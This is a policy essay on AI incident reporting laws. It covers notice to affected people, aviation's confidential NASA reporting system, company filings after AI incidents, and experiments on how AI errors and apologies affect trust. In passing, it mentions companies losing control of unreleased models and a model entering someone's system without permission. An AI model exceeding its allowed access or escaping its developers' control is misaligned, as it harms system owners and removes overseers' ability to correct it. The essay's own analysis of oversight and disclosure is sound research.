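Reporting duties are rarer outside the United States and the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance and proposals in the EU and nineteen countries, including Britain, India, Brazil, South Korea and Kenya. It leaves out the United States and China, which host the leading developers. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 mark cases where the researchers looked for a reporting provision and found none.

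The 74% is a share of records, and one jurisdiction can account for several. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no such provision at all. France and Germany had none of their own but are bound by EU law. The survey describes the situation on July 30, 2026, when several countries were drafting rules.

Most of the 27 existing provisions are weak. Schwab and colleagues looked for four elements in each: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were European, and the third was a Brazilian rule giving courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Nineteen of the 27 had no consequence. Outside the EU, no developer had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

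South Korea's general AI law places binding obligations on developers but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only such channel is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. A Korean bank may therefore report a failing loan model to its supervisor, but the model's developer has no equivalent channel.

India's guidelines for a national AI incident database leave out penalties, separating reporting from punishment so that companies have less to fear from disclosing incidents.

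None of the 27 provisions requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If the same model misreads one scan in each of 200 hospitals, each hospital might report a single error or decide that one case falls below the reporting threshold. An authority that combined the reports could see the flaw and warn every hospital using the model. Without such a warning, no one would tell the patients of hospitals that haven't yet noticed the problem.

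The survey's four elements do not include notice to the person harmed. This omission seems typical of the field, where "reporting" almost always means telling the government.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed combining three ways of collecting incidents. They drew on reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity:

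- Mandatory reports would come from organisations that the law requires to disclose specified incidents.
- Voluntary reports would come from people and organisations with no duty to report, such as an engineer who noticed a near miss.
- Citizen reports would come from the public, including journalists and watchdog groups.

They also proposed an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American plane crashes.

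Collecting reports from developers, employees and affected people makes sense because each group misses different failures. Developers know about problems that occur only in the laboratory. Employees may know what their managers have decided not to report. A benefit claimant may know that a fraud finding is false when everyone at the agency believes it, and Michigan's claimants were well placed to report such errors.

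Citizen reporting collects information from affected people without entitling them to receive any. A patient can't report a missed tumour she doesn't know about. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both accept reports from the public but require officials to review only those from developers. A later CSET paper recommends that mandatory reports record who was affected, which would at least give officials a list of people to contact.

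### Should these laws require individual notice?

Individual notice is largely missing from the political debate too. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They did not ask that companies tell the people and organisations those models had affected.

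It is reasonable to leave individual notice out of laws about catastrophe, because victims usually already know when more than 50 people die or a power grid fails. If California required individual notice under its current trigger, almost no one would be notified, and the car rental firm would not be. A useful duty to notify would need its own, lower trigger, such as a model entering someone's system without permission or an agency finding that its software makes unreliable decisions.

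A lower trigger would bring more letters to affected parties and more lawsuits, which might make developers report less to governments as well. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, developers report candidly in exchange for protection against having the reports used against them. If every report also required a letter to a possible plaintiff, that protection would be worth much less, and developers would have a reason to decide that doubtful events were not reportable. Suppose developers would report 80 of 100 doubtful events in confidence, but only 50 if they also had to send letters. Affected parties would learn of 50 events, and the government would receive 30 fewer reports. Whether that is better overall depends on what officials would have done with those 30 reports.

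An AI law could reduce the conflict by copying European data protection law, which lets the authority overrule a company's decision not to notify the people affected. The company would quickly report unclear cases to an official without having to notify those people first, and the official, who doesn't have to fear a lawsuit, would help decide who should be told.

Another objection is that disclosure could come too early. Under Article 73, a provider may have to report when its system has only probably caused harm. If a patient is told at that point that software missed her tumour, the claim could be false, and a retraction a month later would do little to reassure her. English hospitals already handle such uncertainty by telling patients in stages. Uncertainty is a better reason to word the first message carefully than to withhold it, particularly if a repeat scan would settle the question.

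Developers might also worry that a notice would describe a weakness before they had fixed it. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but the owner of a system that a model has already entered still needs to know where the weakness is.

Some people would receive two notices, because medical and data breach rules already require some disclosures. But those rules don't cover failures that only the developer knows about. A hospital can't tell patients about a flaw that the developer has reported only to an authority. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to inform deployers when they correct a noncompliant high-risk system, although the EU has postponed that duty as well. Informing patients would take one more requirement, that hospitals pass the information on to them.

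Individual notice could also make reports more accurate, because the people affected can check them. Cruise's first two written reports left out the dragging. If the law had required Cruise to send the injured woman a copy, she or her lawyer could have pointed out the omission, and Cruise's lawyers would have had a reason to read the draft more carefully.

A modest first step would be to make developers report to the government whether and when they notified the people affected, without requiring them to notify anyone. Arnold and Llerena include how quickly OpenAI alerted affected parties among the questions that stronger laws could help answer. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department add to what a report must contain, so the department could require developers to state whom an incident affected and when they told those people. A developer that had told no one would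 have to report that to an official, who could ask why.

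## Evidence on learning and trust

The AI Incident Reporting Act would offer developers protection in return for candid reports. American aviation has offered pilots similar protection for half a century through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim call that system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, though it does not inform passengers.

### How aviation learns from near misses

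In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, responded with a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots. The system works in five steps:

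1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant or mechanic sends NASA a report of something they did or saw that they believe compromised safety.
2. NASA's staff read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They delete the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify them.
4. They return the top strip of the form to the reporter as proof of filing and destroy the original, as the pilot-training site Boldmethod explains.
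5. NASA adds the anonymous account to a database, publishes lessons in a newsletter and sends out alerts about serious hazards.

The strip is valuable because a pilot who files within ten days can avoid FAA penalties for a minor violation, according to the magazine Flying. The FAA also promises not to use the report itself in disciplinary action (NASA, 2021). Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board handle accidents separately.

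NASA's programme director told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that the agency had by then received a million reports without once revealing who sent them. She credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during takeoff, landing and other critical moments. Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million by 2023. These figures show that pilots trust the system, but not how many crashes it has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same years.

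Suppose a pilot mishears an altitude and passes dangerously close to another plane. The pilot reports it, NASA warns other crews about the confusing instruction, and the passengers on both planes never hear about it. NASA could not tell them later because it has destroyed the details that would identify the flights. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* states that NASA handles the reports to keep the reporter and "all parties involved" anonymous, which brings in more reports.

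Passengers lose little by not being told about a near miss, because once they have landed, the danger is over and there is nothing they need to do. But a patient whose tumour the software missed is still in danger, and so is a company whose stolen passwords still work. Aviation's success is therefore good evidence for confidential reporting of near misses, but much weaker evidence for keeping quiet about failures whose harm is still growing.

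### Systems for learning and systems for accountability

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few of the systems served both learning and accountability. The table gives a simplified comparison of systems designed for learning and systems designed for accountability.

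| Feature | Built for learning | Built for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual operator | An agency with no power to punish | A regulator |
| Participation | Mostly voluntary | Mostly mandatory |
| Typical events | Near misses and minor incidents | Deaths, serious injuries and major malfunctions |
| Reporter's identity | Often hidden from the regulator | Usually known to the regulator |
| Example | NASA's aviation system | Manufacturers' reports of device malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration |

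Both kinds of reporting system can collect many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are required to report, send 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database. Regulators can also have a reason not to want reports, because a long list of failures may reflect badly on their supervision. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to worry about this.

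The AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting mandatory while promising not to punish developers for what they report, so it fits neither column. Whether developers would report candidly probably depends on whether they believed that promise, and the Commerce Department doesn't have a fifty-year record of keeping it.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model without success. Its programme, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railroads, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect a programme for AI could also fail. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. AI failures also occur in hospitals, banks and courts, whereas a confusing altitude instruction concerns only people who fly or direct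 planes.

### Can confidential reports and individual notice coexist?

The argument against combining confidential reporting with disclosure to affected people is that a letter to an affected person reveals what the reporter wanted to keep private. Wei and Heim found that fear of identification is a main reason people don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. An engineer who knows that a report will lead to 200 letters to patients, and probably some lawsuits, may decide not to file it.

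Most reports would not raise this problem, though. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, 300 of every 301 reports could stay confidential without keeping news of an injury from anyone. Aviation already separates near misses from harmful events in this way.

Reports are difficult to handle when they reveal real harm that only an insider knows about. For example, an engineer might reveal in confidence that an update made a company's scan-reading software miss small tumours. If the agency deletes every name from the report, no one can warn the patients, but if it passes the report to the hospitals, the company may work out who wrote it.

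The agency could get around this with alerts like NASA's. It would keep the software's name, remove the engineer's, and tell every hospital using that version to recheck its scans. Each hospital would then find its affected patients and write to them based on its own check. Patients' lawyers could use the letters and the scans in court, but not the engineer's report. Pennsylvania already makes a similar distinction between the notice a patient receives and the staff discussion behind it.

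This would protect the engineer better than the company, which would still face the lawsuits. That seems right. Aviation's immunity also benefits the pilot or mechanic who reports a problem, whereas a duty to notify patients falls on an organisation. A company that wants to avoid notifying people could still discourage its staff from reporting, so the engineer would also need protection from dismissal.

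Internal reports rose at the University of Michigan's hospitals after the disclosure programme began, which is the most direct evidence on whether notifying individuals discourages staff from reporting. Wei and Heim's case studies can't answer this question because they did not compare reporting before and after a duty to notify individuals, or weigh the costs of reporting systems against their benefits.

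### What companies changed in their filings after incidents

Public disclosure should produce evidence of learning that outsiders can check. For example, if a company's chatbot harms someone in a way the company had never warned about, its next filing for investors ought to mention that kind of harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents. They sorted each into one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and checked whether the company's filings named that type before and after the incident. Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

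| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) | 944 (49.7%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) | 957 (50.3%) |
| Total | 852 (44.8%) | 1,049 (55.2%) | 1,901 (100%) |

The right-hand group of 1,049 cases is the better test, because in those cases the company had something to add. The company added the risk in only 99 of them (9%), and in none of the 65 involving harms to the information ecosystem, such as the Turkish news outlets' lost traffic.

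Among the 845 incidents whose risk type the company warned about both before and after, the company left the warning unchanged in 378 cases and reworded it without adding anything about the risk in 368. It added information about the risk in 66 cases, mentioned the technology, product or harm involved in 23, and reported the incident itself in 10. A company that had already described a risk well might have had little to add, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that many of the warnings were general sentences about the company's AI as a whole.

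Companies disclosed more over time. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, disclosures of many different risks rose together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that companies were reacting more to general attention to AI than to their own failures.

Companies had disclosed the risk in their filings beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24% where they used someone else's. A hospital chain that buys its scan-reading software belongs to the second group, so its filings are especially unlikely to warn of the risk.

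Companies may still have learned from their failures. Filings are written for investors, and a company can repair a system without telling investors, as Cruise did when it recalled its collision software. Allmendinger and colleagues observe that this and similar repairs followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. A company's filings are therefore weak evidence of what it has learned, and requiring longer filings may not make its systems safer.

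### Who breaks the news of an AI error

Organisations also keep failures quiet because they expect to lose people's trust. Researchers have tested this expectation mostly in short experiments with chatbots and robots, where errors do little harm.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people online to chat with a friendly bot named Drew. After some small talk, Drew gave them false health advice, for example that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later, one group got the correction from Drew, another from an "expert" bot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a webpage.

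The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But people rated trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew delivered the correction, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did and 4.76 for the webpage. These differences are medium-sized, about 0.6 standard deviations. People also rated Drew's expertise higher, by a similar margin.

The true gap in trustworthiness could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The reported statistics imply that the comparison used only 102 of the 120 participants. Every group received a correction, so the experiment can't show whether Drew would have kept more trust by staying silent. It does suggest that if people will learn of an error anyway, its source is better off telling them.

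Research on people supports the same conclusion. Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for confessing before a third party exposes you. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, note that confessing first earns more trust than being exposed by others, and that the detail in the confession seems to matter. Cruise's plan to play a video and wait for questions would presumably have earned little of this trust even if the connection had worked.

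Two other experiments compared acknowledging an error with ignoring it. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant that made mistakes. People trusted the assistant more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did nothing about them, and telling them early tended to work better. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, tested 357 people with a customer-service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. An apology, an explanation of the error and a list of alternative options each produced more trust than no attempt at repair, but asking the customer for help did not.

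In both experiments, people could usually see the mistake for themselves. A chatbot that ignores a complaint about the wrong pair of jeans looks incompetent or rude, but a patient doesn't know that software has misread a scan until someone tells them.

### Errors that people had not noticed

The best evidence on unnoticed failures comes from food delivery. Mason Jenkins, Paul Fombelle and Mary Steffel worked with a delivery company to study orders that were going to arrive one to fifteen minutes late. Some customers received an apology before the food came and others did not, and the researchers tracked their purchases for 90 days (MSI, *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?*, 2022).

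Customers who received the apology were less likely to order again, and those who did order waited longer and spent less. The company lost an estimated $65,171 as a result, and adding a five-dollar discount did not significantly help. Northeastern University's *The customer might always be right, but apologies actually backfire* reports that surveyed customers who had received an apology also trusted the company less.

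Customers who received only a neutral notice of the new delivery time were more satisfied than those who got an apology, because the apology made them see a delay they might have overlooked as a failure. Apologising raised satisfaction when customers had already complained or the company had cancelled the order. Belk College of Business' *The Science of Silence* adds that apologising for a problem that might never happen lowers satisfaction unnecessarily. This is a minor reason not to write to patients before someone has checked whether the software misread their scans.

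A late dinner is much less serious than a missed tumour, and the researchers say that a company should tell customers about a hazardous defect. But the finding weakens the argument that companies benefit from being honest about hidden errors. The customers who kept their trust in the delivery company did so partly because they didn't know about its failure. If the same is true of hidden AI errors, organisations will lose business by disclosing them voluntarily, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory when the error matters. A common rule would also keep honest companies from losing customers to competitors that don't disclose.

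In experiments described in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, admitting to AI use lowered trust, and being exposed by someone else lowered it further. Such research is often cited in the debate over mandatory disclosure, but nobody in these experiments had to report an error, so they provide little evidence of how a patient would respond to the news that software had missed a tumour.

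### Apologies, explanations and promises

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants compared plain, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. They mostly preferred the explanatory ones, but leaned towards empathic ones when the chatbot had shown bias and had no clear favourite when it had made something up. The study measured which apology people preferred, and did not include a response without an apology.

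People's preferences may differ from their behaviour. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a later experiment by Konopka and Wiesche with 261 people. Apologies and explanations restored trust to a similar degree, but people who got an explanation were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot.

In *Oops, I Did It Again*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people work on a physical task with a robot that kept failing. People rated the robot more highly when it signalled that it had failed. Promising to improve is riskier. Their review of earlier research cites one study in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A hospital would therefore be wise to promise only what it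 controls, such as having a second radiologist read every scan.

Repeated errors make it harder for any response to restore trust. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully. *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that in such research the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover. Patients' trust may be even harder to restore, because some think that a doctor can learn from a mistake but an AI system can't, according to the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*.

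Findings conflict on whether AI agents should accept blame for their failures. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants preferred AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely to agents that blamed others. But *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment in which blaming external causes was the most effective way to repair trust. The two experiments used different tasks, and the first had a small sample. Whichever account patients would prefer, a hospital should tell them what went wrong, including any warnings about the software that the hospital ignored.

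### When people should trust a system less

In most of these experiments, higher trust is the measure of success. That is a strange goal for a disclosure duty, because people can also come to trust an untrustworthy system. The chatbot Drew made the same error in all three of Sen and Lee's groups, but people who heard it correct itself rated its expertise higher. The researchers had scripted the correction, so it didn't show that Drew could catch its own mistakes.

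A better goal is calibration, where people trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for one answer. In the earlier conversations, some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

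When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistants that were always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, about as often as those that were always right (38%). Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The first experiment used 123 psychology students and puzzles that most people find difficult, and participants got feedback within minutes. A patient may wait months to find out whether an AI was right, and may never find out without a letter disclosing the failure.

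A simple calculation shows how far trust should fall after a failure. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that her hospital's software misses 1% of tumours, and a 10% chance that it misses 10%. On average, she expects it to miss 1.9%. Then she learns that it missed hers. The worse software is ten times as likely to miss a tumour, so the chance that her hospital has it rises from 10% to about 53%, and the miss rate she should expect triples to about 5.7%. A warm apology should not persuade her to trust the software as much as before.

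She could also overreact. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people sometimes trust computers less than they should, and a patient who refused all AI readings after one error might end up with a less accurate doctor. The hospital can help by including the software's miss rate in the letter. If it rechecked 1,000 known tumours and the software missed 12, she can practically rule out the worse kind of software and trust it nearly as much as before. If the software missed 100, she should ask for a radiologist.
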